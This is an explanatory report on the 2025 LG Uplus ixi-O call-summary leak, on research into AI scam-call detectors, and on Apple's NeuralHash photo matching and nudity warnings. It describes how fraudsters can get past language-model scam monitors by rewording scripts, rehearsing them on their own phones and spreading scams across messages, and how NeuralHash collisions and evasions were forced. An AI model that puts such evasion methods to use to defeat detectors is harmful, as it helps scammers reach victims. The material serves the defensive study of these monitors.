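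LG Uplus found out at 10 a.m. on 3 December, 14 hours into the leak, when someone reported seeing summaries of other people's calls. Bizhankook's *'The Most Sensitive Personal Information' AI Call Summaries Trigger Security Warning* describes two days of work to block access to the leaked information. LG Uplus reported the leak to the Personal Information Protection Commission at about 9 a.m. on 6 December and announced it publicly the same day. It phoned the affected customers and texted those it couldn't reach.

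The strangers could see a summary of each call, its time and the other party's phone number. LG Uplus said the leak included no identity numbers, financial information, full transcripts or names from customers' contact lists. "Financial information" here presumably means items such as account numbers, since a summary of a call to a bank could easily mention a debt.

The company's list of leaked items includes the phone number of the other person on the call, but not the customer's own. A stranger who read about someone's illness could therefore call the friend who had been told about it. The 36 people counted are all customers, so the total number affected must be higher. LG Uplus has described contacting its customers, but has not mentioned contacting the people they talked to.

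The company says it kept the summaries encrypted. Encryption protects them from a thief who copies the server's disks, but not from a server that decrypts a summary and sends it to the wrong customer. If the key had been stored only on the customer's phone, the strangers would have received unreadable data, but a customer who lost her phone would have needed another way to recover the key. Hwang Seok-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, told Bizhankook that the design lacked a second or third safeguard against operating errors. One such safeguard might have been for the app to check that each summary belonged to the phone's owner.

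### Which functions used a server

On 10 December, LG Uplus published a correction explaining where each function ran. The company said "current technological limitations" forced it to run some of them on servers, Asia Business Daily reported. The table combines the correction with press accounts of the app's other functions.

| Function | Where it ran in December 2025 | What a server received |
|---|---|---|
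| Speech-to-text and live subtitles | Phone | No call audio, according to LG Uplus |
| Voice phishing detection | Phone | No call audio, according to LG Uplus |
| Fake-voice detection | Phone | No call audio, according to LG Uplus |
| Call summaries | Server | The call's transcript; the server kept the summary for up to six months |
| Searching past calls | Not specified in the correction | The user's questions and the answers, kept for six months |
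| Assistant that answers questions during a call | Partly on Google's servers | The part of the conversation containing the request |

To summarize a call, the phone transcribed it and sent the text to the server, which wrote the summary and, according to LG Uplus, immediately deleted the text. The company kept the summaries so that customers could still read them after changing phones or reinstalling the app, and this created the store of summaries that leaked.

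The correction did not name the model that wrote the summaries. In July 2026, *On-device Agentic AI* (Lee, 2026), by a researcher at LG's AI laboratory, identified it as Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's cloud models, while describing the model that replaced it in ixi-O. The text of a customer's call therefore probably passed through Google's cloud as well as LG Uplus's own systems.

It is also unclear whether the phishing detector sent LG Uplus any information about its verdicts. The correction did not cover this, but such information might explain the published monthly counts of flagged calls.

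### The advertising and the privacy policy

When the app launched in November 2024, LG (2024) listed four functions that it provided in an on-device environment: answering calls, live subtitles, phishing detection, and recording and summaries. Later in the announcement, LG claimed only that "most" functions ran on the device and that actual voice data did not pass through a server. The second claim did not rule out sending a transcript. The Korea Times' *LG Uplus rolls out call assistant AI service ixi-O* left out these qualifications and reported that the functions, including summaries, worked "all within an on-device environment".

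A year later, on 13 November 2025, LG Uplus held a press conference about the new in-call assistant. Choi Yoon-ho, who led the company's work on AI agents, told reporters that recordings and summaries were stored safely on customers' phones. The leak began 19 days later. Choi's statement may have been literally true, since a summary can be on both a phone and a server, but few listeners would have guessed there was a second copy.

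At the same event, the company's chief technology officer, Lee Sang-yeop, addressed the worry that the assistant would expose private conversations to Google. Bizhankook's *"AI Search During Calls" LG Uplus Partners with Google* reports him saying that conversations were processed only on the phone unless the assistant needed to search for something, in which case the server would receive only the relevant segment and delete it afterwards. This may be true of the assistant, but not of the whole app, which was sending full transcripts off the phone to be summarised.

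After the leak, LG Uplus pointed out that its privacy policy had disclosed the storage. The Asia Business Daily reports that, under the policy, the company kept detailed summaries, one-line summaries, keywords, suggested tasks and searches of past conversations for six months. It also sent full transcripts and summaries to Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft for analysis to improve the service, with a retention period of 18 months.

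Keeping transcripts for 18 months is hard to reconcile with the company's later statement that it deleted the text as soon as it had made the summary. The most likely explanation is that the company had two separate data flows, one for producing the summary and another for research. 박 (2026), in *[단독] LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화*, supports this, reporting in August 2026 that LG Uplus had until then used only full call transcripts to train its AI, under the research-data heading in its terms. If so, the December correction was accurate about the summary function but left out the copy of the conversation that was kept longest. The three cloud companies may only have stored and processed the data for LG Uplus, without using it for themselves.

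The policy made the storage lawful to the extent that customers had agreed to it. But a customer who heard "on-device" in an advertisement had little reason to look for a list of servers in the privacy policy.

### The scam detector's part in the leak

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the phishing detector leaked anything. It ran on the phone, and the strangers saw summaries, not scam verdicts. The incident is therefore poor evidence that on-device scam detection is unsafe. If ixi-O had contained only its detectors, the server would have had no summaries for a faulty cache to send out.

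The detector and the summary function nevertheless shared an app and a brand, and both used the phone's transcript of the call. The detector needs the transcript only during the call, but a summary has to be kept to be useful. So a customer might trust the app because its scam detector kept her words on the phone, and then have the same words sent to a server after the call, with no way to tell from the call itself.

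Users could have discovered part of it by going offline after a call, the same test that works for AntiScam Pango, because the new summary should have failed to appear. But people have little reason to run this test on an app they believe runs on the phone.

New functions had also made stored conversations more valuable. ixi-O 2.0, released in October 2025, let users ask questions about old calls, such as what a friend had wanted for her birthday. It also analysed the style and emotional tone of their conversations, according to Financial News' *LG Uplus Unveils AI Call App 'ixi-O 2.0' with Personalized Features* (2025), and offered summary templates for estate agents and salespeople. These functions didn't change what the scam detector looked for, but they turned an app that could warn about fraud into one that kept a searchable record of people's private lives. An inspection of the detector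 alone would miss this form of function creep.

The friend who talked about her birthday had not agreed to any of this, and LG Uplus mentioned only the customer's consent in its correction. South Korean law generally allows people to record their own calls without telling the other person, but the friend may not expect a phone company to keep a summary of what she said for six months. She could hear the in-call assistant, because it speaks to both people on the line, but she had no sign that software would summarise the call afterwards.

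### Summaries move to the phone, and audio moves off it

In its correction, LG Uplus promised to explain more clearly what ran on the device and to move every function it could onto the device. It was already testing a 2.4-billion-parameter language model that would write summaries on the phone. The resulting system, which Lee describes, uses a smaller model from LG's EXAONE family, with 1.2 billion parameters.

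The laboratory trained this model partly on phone conversations written by a language model, full of interruptions, slang and the kinds of mistakes speech-to-text software makes. A stronger "teacher" model summarised each call, and a further step checked the summary for invented or missing details and corrected it. The small model learned from the corrected summaries.

Another AI model, GPT-5.2, scored the results out of 100. The small model received 76.8 for summaries and Gemini 2.0 Flash received 46.8. Averaged over summaries, keywords and suggested tasks, they scored 80.0 and 57.4. The comparison favoured the small model, which had been trained on these exact tasks, and its makers designed the scoring. Even so, when trained without the invented calls, it averaged 58.2, about the same as Gemini. Summary quality may therefore not have been the main obstacle to keeping the summaries on the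 phone, although memory and battery use could have been.

Lee also reports that the change greatly reduced server costs. This gives LG Uplus a commercial reason to keep its promise, which is probably more dependable than embarrassment over a leak. It is unclear whether all customers now have the new version, or whether the company still backs up the summaries their phones produce. If it does, the same cache error could happen again, because the summaries leaked from where they were stored, not from where the model ran.

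In December 2025, LG Uplus stressed that call audio was not sent to a server or kept in long-term storage. But by August 2026, according to 박, the company had begun collecting original recordings from ixi-O users who consented, to train its AI and improve phishing detection.

There is a good argument for collecting the recordings, since they could supply the innocent calls that police recordings lack. But a recording reveals more than a transcript, including a voice that software can recognise. Unless the company removes the other person's side of the call, it also collects the voice of someone who never saw the consent form. LG Uplus can still call its phishing detector on-device if the detector runs entirely on the phone, even if the company uses it as a reason to collect recordings from customers' phones.

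### What the regulator did

On 6 December, the day LG Uplus reported the leak, the science ministry and the privacy commission said they would make ISMS-P, a previously optional security and privacy certificate, compulsory for the main personal-data systems of public agencies, mobile operators and large online platforms. 매일경제's *Korea to tighten data-security rules after LG Uplus AI call-service leak* presents this as a response to a string of security failures. The ixi-O leak can hardly have been the main cause, since LG Uplus reported it only that day.

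Certification might lead a company to test its cache settings more carefully. It would be less likely to catch a misleading advertisement, because a company can protect its servers well and still give customers the impression that its app doesn't use any.

Under further changes in September 2026, companies must notify people when they learn that a leak may have happened, whereas before they could wait for confirmation, according to the law firm Hwawoo (2026). They must notify the people the data is about. That could include the person at the other end of a summarised call, since her phone number was in the leaked data, but a company may have no easy way to explain to her why it holds a summary of her conversation.

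The commission does not appear to have published a decision on the ixi-O leak. In July 2026, LG Uplus was referred to investigators over destroyed servers, but in a separate case that began with a leak reported in August 2025. The commission also fined KT about 54 billion won that July over a hacking incident, according to An (2026) in *'Personal Data Breach' at KTCorporation*. Neither outcome shows how the commission views ixi-O.

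The silence may simply be due to a backlog. 최 (2026) reports in *개인정보위, 대형 유출 '중요사건'으로 묶는다⋯12·6·3개월 처리체계 도입* that cases the commission decided in the first half of 2026 had taken an average of 369 days from the start of the investigation. At that pace, an investigation opened on the day LG Uplus reported the leak would end on 10 December 2026. The commission had 31 investigators and received 432 leak reports in those six months, almost as many as in all of 2025.

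In October 2026 the commission announced that it would prioritise cases to manage its load. Leaks that affect at least a million people, or cause great public concern, will get a dedicated team and a decision within 12 months. The commission aims to settle minor cases within three months, at an early stage and without a full investigation where possible. This is a sensible way to use 31 people, but a leak with 36 victims would probably count as minor, even though the undisclosed part of ixi-O's data flow concerned every customer who used its summaries.

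## Experiments on detecting scam conversations and evading detection

Phone makers have published little about how often their monitors make mistakes, so the most detailed evidence comes from academic experiments. In these tests, large language models catch nearly all scam calls, and small models can come close after training on similar calls. But many of the test conversations are artificial, fraudsters can change their wording to get past a detector, and there is little evidence on whether a warning stops people from paying.

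### Warning early and being right

Shen and colleagues tested five large models, including GPT-4o, on Chinese transcripts. Some transcripts came from real calls on sites such as YouTube, and others were artificial, with innocent conversations written to include suspicious words. The models judged each call after every turn, with or without the option of answering "uncertain". The table compares these results with earlier ones for models that read the whole call after it ended. Each range covers the five models.

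| Method | Recall, real calls | Precision, real calls | Recall, artificial calls | Precision, artificial calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose "fraud" or "safe" after every turn | 98–100% | 94–100% | 98–100% | 70–94% |
| May answer "uncertain" and wait | 90–98% | 100% | 90–98% | 77–100% |
| Reads the whole call afterwards | 72–96% | 98–100% | 86–98% | 95–100% |

The model caught fewer scams when it read the whole call than when it judged the call turn by turn, even though the whole call gave it more information. This is probably because a turn-by-turn detector gets many chances to raise an alarm, though that also means many chances to raise a false one. If a detector had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each turn, independently of the others, it would flag about 25% of innocent 28-turn calls.

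The innocent calls that most often caused false alarms involved checking someone's identity, sharing financial information or making an urgent decision, all of which are common in real calls from banks.

Vo and colleagues measured how quickly a detector improves as it processes more of a call. The probability that the model scored a randomly chosen scam call higher than a randomly chosen innocent one was 95.3% after 10 seconds, 98.4% after 20 seconds and 99.6% after a minute. But the calls were computer-generated speech, and real fraudsters may take longer to reveal what they want. The experiment also couldn't measure how long the model took to react to the first sign of fraud, because nobody had marked where that sign occurred.

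Romance and investment scams can take weeks, so a useful warning may come many messages before the request for money. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PreScam*, built a test for this from 177,989 reports that people had submitted to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. They used language models to turn the reports into 11,573 structured conversations. A detector's "alert time" is the number of turns between its first alert and the point where the scammer tries to get money or information:

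alert time = turn at which the final stage begins − turn of the first alert

A detector could get an excellent alert time by flagging everything immediately, so Sun and colleagues set each model's threshold to give a 10% false positive rate. Models trained for the task predicted the final stage much better than general-purpose language models, but the models still struggled to follow how the risk grew. Every conversation came from a scam report, so a false positive in this test is an alert too early in a scam, and the test does not measure how often the models would flag a real romance.

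*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its system usually identified the right kind of scam within one or two turns of the first evidence. But it read conversations in which customers were trying to explain scams to customer service staff, whereas a fraudster tries to hide the scam.

### Removing personal details before the analysis

A phone could use a large cloud model without sending it the full conversation. Wang and colleagues designed MASK, a system that first removes private information on the phone and lets users choose how much to remove. They tried four methods on transcripts of real Chinese calls and gave the results to four cloud models.

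| What the cloud model receives | Recall | Precision | Personal details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcript | 94–96% | 96–100% | None |
| Transcript with labels in place of names, numbers and other details | 92–100% | 89–100% | 100% |
| Summary written by a small model | 72–78% | 97–100% | 90% |
| Counts of words typical of scams | 32–98% | 49–100% | 100% |
| Counts of each type of personal detail | 6–16% | 21–100% | 100% |

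Replacing details with labels worked almost as well as sending the original. Labels, as in "Hello, is this [Name]?", hide who the user is but preserve the course of the conversation, including any threats and pressure. Summaries often left out this pressure, and models given summaries missed about a quarter of the scams. The counts removed so much information that most models did little better than guessing.

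The 100% figure for labels is less reassuring than it looks. Wang and colleagues looked for leftover personal details with the same kinds of software that had removed them, so they might not have counted a name that the software missed. Labels also don't hide what a call is about. "My brother is back in the psychiatric ward" contains no name or number but could still identify the brother to someone who knows the family.

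Even so, this step would be a sensible addition to a cloud service like Google's Enhanced protection, because it would remove the other person's details as well as the user's.

### Models small enough for a phone

The small general-purpose models that Wang and colleagues tested were 62% to 79% accurate, but they made very different kinds of error. If half the calls in the test were scams, which would fit the published figures, Google's Gemma 3 caught 98% of the scams but flagged about 74% of the innocent calls. When Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoned before answering, it caught every scam and flagged about 43% of the innocent calls. When it answered directly, it flagged only about 10% of the innocent calls but missed half the scams.

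Training on real scam calls can make small models much more accurate. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 571 calls released by the South Korean police in which fraudsters posed as prosecutors, divided them into thousands of excerpts, and added an equal number of innocent excerpts. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters from 55% to 91%, and that of an LG model with 2.4 billion from 58% to 94%. GPT-4o scored 90% without this training. The best model reached 98%, but it had 10.8 billion parameters, more than any model that Ehsani and colleagues ran on their phone.

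Even at 94%, the LG model would raise many false alarms. It wrongly flagged 6% of all the test excerpts, or about 12% of the innocent ones. If it flagged innocent calls at the same rate in ordinary use, and one call in 1,000 was a scam, fewer than one alert in 100 would be right. Training worked less well for another small Korean model, which reached only 74% and missed nearly half the scams.

In *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters to rate a conversation from 0 (safe) to 10 (certain scam) after each exchange. One language model wrote the 600 training and 40 test conversations, and another supplied the correct ratings. The best model, with 1 billion parameters, was off by 1.56 points on average, enough to turn "uncertain" (4) into "high risk" (6). A larger model was off by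 2.06 points and tended to rate harmless conversations too high.

The other two models did much worse. One was wrong by 5.58 points on average, which is worse than always answering 5, since that answer could never be wrong by more than 5 points. The other often continued the conversation instead of rating it. A model that fits on a phone may still not reliably produce a usable verdict.

Training a model on fraud doesn't guarantee that it can recognise innocent messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested five models on text messages, including 175,430 scams collected from Reddit. One model, which its makers had trained specifically to detect fraud, wrongly flagged 60.2% of the innocent messages. None of the five was good enough to deploy, according to the paper. The researchers gave the models a one-line instruction and no examples, so more careful instructions might have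 helped. The online service running GPT-5 also rejected 6,149 scam messages without classifying them, often because of their language. A monitor that relies on such a service needs a rule for handling the messages the service rejects.

### What the tests leave out

Real calls are private, so researchers often have a language model write calls instead. In *Advanced Real-Time Fraud Detection Using RAG-Based LLMs*, Singh, Singh and Singh (2025) wrote policies for three imaginary banks, such as never asking for a full card number, and had a language model write calls in which the supposed employee followed or broke them. Their detector looked up the bank's policy and checked the call against it, and they reported 97.98% accuracy on 100 such calls. This shows that a language model can apply a clear written rule, but not that the detector would recognise a fraudster whose request isn't covered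 by a policy.

Artificial calls can also contain clues that real calls don't. Vo and colleagues tested a simple model that used only the length of each call. Its results varied widely between runs, but the runs' combined score was 86% on a measure where the full model scored over 99%. The scam and innocent calls in their collection must therefore have differed in length, and a detector could use that difference without picking up any signs of fraud. On a larger Mandarin collection, the full model's design classified only 71% of calls correctly.

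Most of these tests also contain about as many scams as innocent conversations. This makes models easier to compare, but the results, like the South Korean companies' accuracy figures, are a poor guide to precision in daily life.

A more basic problem is the shortage of innocent calls that sound alarming. Shen and colleagues reported nearly perfect precision on real calls but much lower precision on artificial ones full of suspicious words, so the choice of innocent calls can matter more than the choice of model. Kim and colleagues took their innocent examples from a single scenario, in which a real police officer summons someone. This is a good test for a detector of fake prosecutors, but it can't show how the detector would treat an urgent call from a hospital or a relative. Ghafariasl and colleagues paired each scam with a legitimate conversation on a similar subject, which is better,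 though a language model wrote both.

Evidence about different groups of people is thin:

- **Language:** Most of these experiments used English, Chinese or Korean. The small Turkish experiment by Eren and colleagues is a useful exception, but its 100 conversations are too few to measure a low false positive rate.
- **Accent:** Vo and colleagues used 47 synthetic voices with various English accents. Their main results combine all the voices, so a detector that did badly with one accent could still get a high score.
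- **Age:** Ghafariasl and colleagues designed their test around older victims, but a language model imagined what those people would say. The experiment therefore can't show whether detectors work less well for older people.

These gaps matter for fairness as well as safety. A monitor that handles an accent poorly might miss scams aimed at people with that accent, or flag innocent callers who have it.

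### How fraudsters can evade a detector

Rewording is the best-measured way to evade detection. In *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite scam messages to sound more ordinary. They compared how well three models recognised 530 original scams and 126 altered ones, mixed with innocent messages. The models' instructions included examples of unaltered scams.

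| Model | Recall, original scams | Recall, altered scams | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 67% | 87% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85% | 72% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 70% | 69% | 62% |

Each model missed roughly twice as many scams after the rewriting. Claude's accuracy hardly changed because it also flagged fewer innocent messages in the second test, so accuracy alone would not have shown most of the rewriting's effect. All three models are now old, and better ones may catch more rewritten scams, though a phone can run only small models.

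These were single messages, which probably made evasion easier. A fraudster can leave the request for money out of the first message but has to make it eventually, so a monitor that follows the whole conversation has another chance to detect the scam.

Training a model on altered scams helps it detect them. In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama model on 20,000 ordinary scams, altered scams and innocent messages. It then scored 87% on the altered test, compared with 59% when it was given altered examples in its instructions instead. Having four simpler programs judge each message first, and using Llama only when they disagreed, raised accuracy to 90% and cut the average time per message on a laptop from 1.9 seconds to 0.8.

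That result probably overstates the protection against real fraudsters. The researchers altered the training messages using nearly the same instructions as for the test messages, so the model was trained on the kind of rewriting it was tested on, and a fraudster could use a different kind. The combined system also missed 27% of romance scams but only about 3% of finance scams, presumably because affectionate messages contain fewer obvious signs of a scam than loan offers do.

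Fraudsters can also spread a scam over many messages that each look harmless. This works best against a monitor that judges each message separately, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that current models have difficulty detecting such scams even when they can see the earlier turns. Giving the monitor a longer memory should help, but the phone would have to store more of a private conversation and use more power to analyse it.

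A fraudster may instead persuade the victim to continue in an app that the phone doesn't monitor. The invitation to switch apps is a warning sign, and a monitor can react to it before the conversation moves. But people who meet through a dating site or a second-hand marketplace often switch apps for innocent reasons, so an alert for every invitation would soon annoy users.

Scammers could also exploit mistakes in speech recognition, since a detector that reads a transcript can't react to words missing from it. Accidental mistakes seemed to make little difference in Eren and colleagues' Turkish test, where the models did about as well on the original transcripts as on versions corrected by a native speaker. However, those were large commercial models, which may be better than smaller ones at guessing the meaning of a garbled sentence, and the test didn't include callers who were trying to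 confuse the software.

AI could make all these methods cheaper. Vo and colleagues cite research showing how a combination of language models, speech recognition and speech synthesis could run scam calls on a large scale. Such a system could vary its wording with every call and talk patiently with thousands of people at once. None of the experiments described here measured how well detectors catch scam calls run by an AI, as opposed to artificial transcripts. Detectors might do fairly well on these calls, because language models wrote many of the conversations used to train and test them, but a system designed to avoid detection would be harder to catch.

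### Rehearsing against the detector

A fraudster can buy the same phone as his victims, call it and see which scripts cause its on-device monitor to give an alert. Android Authority's journalist and his colleague tested Google's monitor in a similar way by trying several scams on it. If nothing about the calls leaves the phone, the maker can't detect this testing. The operator of a cloud service could notice that one account was submitting hundreds of similar conversations, and block it.

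A detector's recall, the share of scams it catches, is less meaningful if scammers can rehearse against it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of scam scripts, and a gang tries 20 scripts on its own phone. On average, two will pass. If the gang uses only those two on thousands of people, the detector may catch almost none of its calls, even though the 90% figure was correct. The gang would have a large advantage, though a script that passed in rehearsal could still cause an alert because real conversations vary with the victim's answers.

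Regular updates reduce this advantage, because a script that passed last month may fail today. They work best if victims report new scams quickly and the maker can respond without retraining the whole model. Changing a written policy, for example, changes what Singh and colleagues' detector looks for. But the gang also receives the updates and can rehearse against them.

A maker can also install different models or thresholds on different phones, so that a scam that evades detection on one phone may still be caught on another. A combination of models on the same phone, as in *Scam Shield*, is harder to fool than its weakest member, but a scammer who can test the whole combination faces less uncertainty than with models that vary between phones. Varying the models would, however, give some users a worse detector than others and give outsiders more versions to check.

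Scammers have a harder time evading checks that don't depend on what they say. *CallShield* (2026) verifies who is calling. People who trust each other share a secret key in advance, and the caller's phone hides a signal in the audio that the other phone can check. A fraudster who clones a son's voice still lacks the key. This would help with calls from people posing as relatives, but not with calls from a stranger who claims to work for a bank, unless the bank had also shared a key.

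*ORACLE* (2026) proposes predicting scams from how a person uses apps. For example, a phone might detect that its owner answered an unknown number, installed a remote-control app and then opened her banking app. A scammer can change his story more easily than he can avoid those steps, which is also why Google blocks some risky actions during calls. But a record of which apps someone opens, and when, can be as revealing as a conversation.

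### Whether people heed a warning

Scam detection helps only if users act on the warning. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Evans and colleagues, 2024) tested this with calls to 72 Americans, half of them legally blind. The participants had signed up for an interview about unwanted communication and didn't know that the researchers would call them the day before it. The call played a recorded scam about either a lower interest rate or their Social Security number and asked them to press one. Some participants heard a short spoken warning first, some a longer one that explained the scam, and some no warning.

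Only two people pressed 1, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, the software that reads a phone's display aloud. The other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Despite the paper's title, the result can't show that warnings protect people, because nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1 either. Many participants never spoke to anyone or heard the message live, and in the interest-rate test, 20 of 36 calls went to voicemail. A recorded message is also much easier to ignore than a person who answers questions and applies pressure.

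Ten people in the interest-rate test hung up after hearing the warning, and several later said they did so because of it. This is modest evidence that people understand a spoken warning and find it credible.

Kim and colleagues studied a more persuasive scam, but in a less realistic setting. They played 98 people a call from a supposed prosecutor, told them the caller might be a real prosecutor or a fraudster, and asked how suspicious they were at five stages. One group had no help. Another received a single warning when the caller began asking about money. The third received an AI model's predictions of what the caller would say next at every stage, so that people could watch them come true.

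| Average suspicion | No help | Single warning | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the questions about money (average of three stages) | 4.67 | 4.68 | 5.29 |
| During those questions | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| At the final stage | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the single-warning group and the group without help, and concluded that one-time alerts have only a temporary effect. The averages suggest a more favorable view of the single warning. The two groups were equally suspicious before the warning, but afterwards the warned group was about a point more suspicious than the group without help and nearly matched the group with predictions. The comparison included the stages before the warning, which may have hidden its effect. With about 33 people in each group, the experiment was also too small to settle whether a single warning has a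 lasting effect.

The predictions are still a promising idea. A victim who reads that the caller will soon ask about her bank accounts, and then hears him do it, has evidence that a "likely scam" label doesn't give her. But the experiment measured participants' suspicion, not their behaviour. They couldn't lose money, and they knew from the start that the call might be a scam.

Real fraudsters also respond to warnings. Kim and colleagues describe how a false prosecutor could answer an alert with legal threats and forged court documents. He might also dismiss the alert as a technical fault or persuade the victim to switch the monitor off. A victim who already believes him may see the warning as one more obstacle to solving her problem. Even an alert that includes reasons may not be enough if she fears arrest.

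Repeated false alarms could make a scammer's task easier. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) summarises earlier research on browser warnings, login alerts and similar notices, which found that people dismissed warnings too often. Some researchers blamed habituation, where people respond less to a notice after seeing it many times. Others found that people misunderstood the warning. People will probably become habituated to scam alerts too, though a siren during a call is more noticeable than a box on a web page. None of the scam call experiments described here exposed people to a series of false alarms and then to a scam, so the size of the effect is unknown.

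Telling users how reliable an alert is might help them respond sensibly. Sharevski and colleagues describe earlier research in which information about a warning's accuracy made people more cautious, although it confused some blind participants. They also found that when a phone company wrongly marked a call "Scam Likely", some screen readers no longer read out the caller's number, so a blind person couldn't tell that it was a call she wanted to answer.

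## Apple's nudity warnings and its abandoned photo scanning

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced two systems that would use people's own devices to check images. One, Communication Safety, warns children about nude pictures in their messages. The other would have compared photos bound for iCloud, Apple's online storage, with known images of child sexual abuse, and reported people who had many of them. Apple released Communication Safety that December and has extended it several times since, but it never released the photo-matching system.

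| | Communication Safety | Photo matching |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Images on a child's device, at first only in Messages | Photos that a user of any age uploads to iCloud |
| What it looks for | Anything that appears to show nudity | Copies of known abuse images |
| Who learns the verdict | The child, and in the original plan sometimes a parent | Apple, then a child-safety organisation and possibly the police |

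### How a photo could lead to a report

Apple needed to recognise illegal images without possessing them. It planned to use a perceptual hash, a short code that should stay the same when someone resizes or crops a picture. According to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021), Apple's version, NeuralHash, first uses a neural network to turn the photo into 128 numbers that describe its visual features. A fixed table of weights combines these into 96 sums, and each sum becomes a 1 if it is positive and a 0 if it isn't. Two photos match if all 96 digits are the same.

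The list of hashes would come from child-safety organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which are legally allowed to hold the images. Apple (2021) promised to include only hashes supplied independently by at least two organisations under different governments. It would then "blind" the list, encrypting it so that a phone could compare photos with it but could not read the list or detect a match. The phone would attach a "safety voucher" to each upload, containing the encrypted result and a small copy of the photo.

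Apple's server could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes this as a new form of private set intersection, a method of finding what two lists have in common. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

The threshold relied on splitting a key into pieces. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each matching photo gives the server one point on the line. The server needs two points to determine the line and find the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. A more complicated curve takes more points to determine, so the designer can choose how many matches the server needs. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers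 to stop Apple from counting the matches on accounts below the threshold.

Once an account passed the threshold, the server would check the small copies with a second hash function that Apple kept secret. An Apple employee would then look at them. If they showed abuse, the employee would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police.

### The claimed error rate

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and got three false matches. A test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced none. The rate per photo is very low, but if a billion people each stored 10,000 photos, there would still be 300,000 false matches. Apple intended the threshold to keep these from leading to accusations.

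With the threshold, Apple claimed, the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. For this calculation it assumed one false match per million photos, about 33 times the rate it had measured. If false matches are independent, a library of *n* photos would have *m* = *n* ÷ 1,000,000 of them on average, and the chance of at least 30 would be:

P = the sum of e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*! for *k* = 30, 31, 32 and so on

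The chance of wrongly flagging an account rises to one in a trillion only when the library has about 5.8 million photos. Apple said it had assumed a library larger than any real one, so its claim is consistent with its assumptions.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that false matches are independent of each other. Parents may take 40 nearly identical photos of a child in the bath, and if one matched, many of the others probably would too, since NeuralHash gives similar pictures the same code. Apple could have reduced this problem by counting such photos only once, and a reviewer would still have seen that they were innocent. The calculation also covers only accidental false matches, not deliberate ones.

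### What researchers found in NeuralHash

Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in its software, and outsiders extracted it in barely two weeks. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of its publication, people had made pictures whose hashes matched those of unrelated images. They also show two pairs of ordinary photos, from a collection of 14 million, whose hashes match by accident. This doesn't contradict Apple's figure, because 14 million photos form about 98 trillion pairs.

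Struppek and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could force a match. They made a stand-in for the secret list from 20,580 photos of dogs, then tried to alter 10,000 other images little by little until each had the same hash as one of the dog photos. They succeeded with about 91%. Some of the altered images had visible patches of colour, but in many the changes were hard to notice.

To frame someone this way, an attacker would need hashes from Apple's list, which he might get by hashing illegal images of his own. He would also have to get at least 30 altered pictures into the victim's iCloud library and make them match under the secret second hash too. Even then, Apple's reviewer would see harmless pictures. An attacker who wanted the victim arrested would do better to plant real abuse images, which would work with any scanner. But many forced matches could still waste reviewers' time.

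Evasion was the more serious weakness. Struppek and colleagues found that ordinary edits could change a photo's hash, so an offender could alter his collection before uploading it. The second hash would not catch these photos because it would check only photos that had already matched. Bhatia and Meng (2022) showed in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* that attackers could evade detection even without access to the network's parameters, because its output changes fairly predictably as the image changes. They proposed a simple cryptographic fix.

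Both teams also found that a hash reveals some information about the picture it came from. Struppek and colleagues concluded that this kind of hashing was not ready for use on people's devices.

### Why Apple dropped the notice to parents

In Apple's original plan for Communication Safety, parents could choose to receive a notice if a child under 13 viewed or sent a picture that the phone had flagged. The child would first get two warnings, and the second would explain that the phone would notify the parents if the child went ahead. If the child stopped there, the phone would send no notice. The notice would not include the picture, but the picture would stay on the child's phone so that the parents could check it.

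On 19 August 2021, more than 90 organisations asked Apple to abandon both this plan and the photo matching. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Communication Safety*, they warned that the adult managing a family's accounts could be an abuser, and that LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents were at particular risk. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* added that these children's messages might trigger notices more often. A notice, even a false positive, could therefore reveal a child's sexuality to a parent who might respond with violence. For example, a father might get a notice when his daughter opens a harmless beach photo from her girlfriend, then take her phone to check the picture and read the rest of their conversation.

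Abelson and colleagues point out that most threats to children come from people they know, including relatives. The same feature can also put adults at risk, because a controlling man could set up his partner's account as a child's. Apple had considered this case and replied that she would see both warnings before anything reached him. That would help, but he might want her to know that he is watching.

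Telling parents could let them step in when a child stays silent. In *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and GCHQ, observe that many abused children never report what happened, out of shame or because the abuser controls them. But the phone can't distinguish protective parents from dangerous ones. Levy and Robinson warn that some parents are themselves offenders, and that parental supervision can put some children in more danger even when the parent can't read the messages.

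Apple removed the notice before releasing the feature in the United States on 13 December 2021. Children could instead choose to message an adult they trusted.

### Communication Safety in 2026

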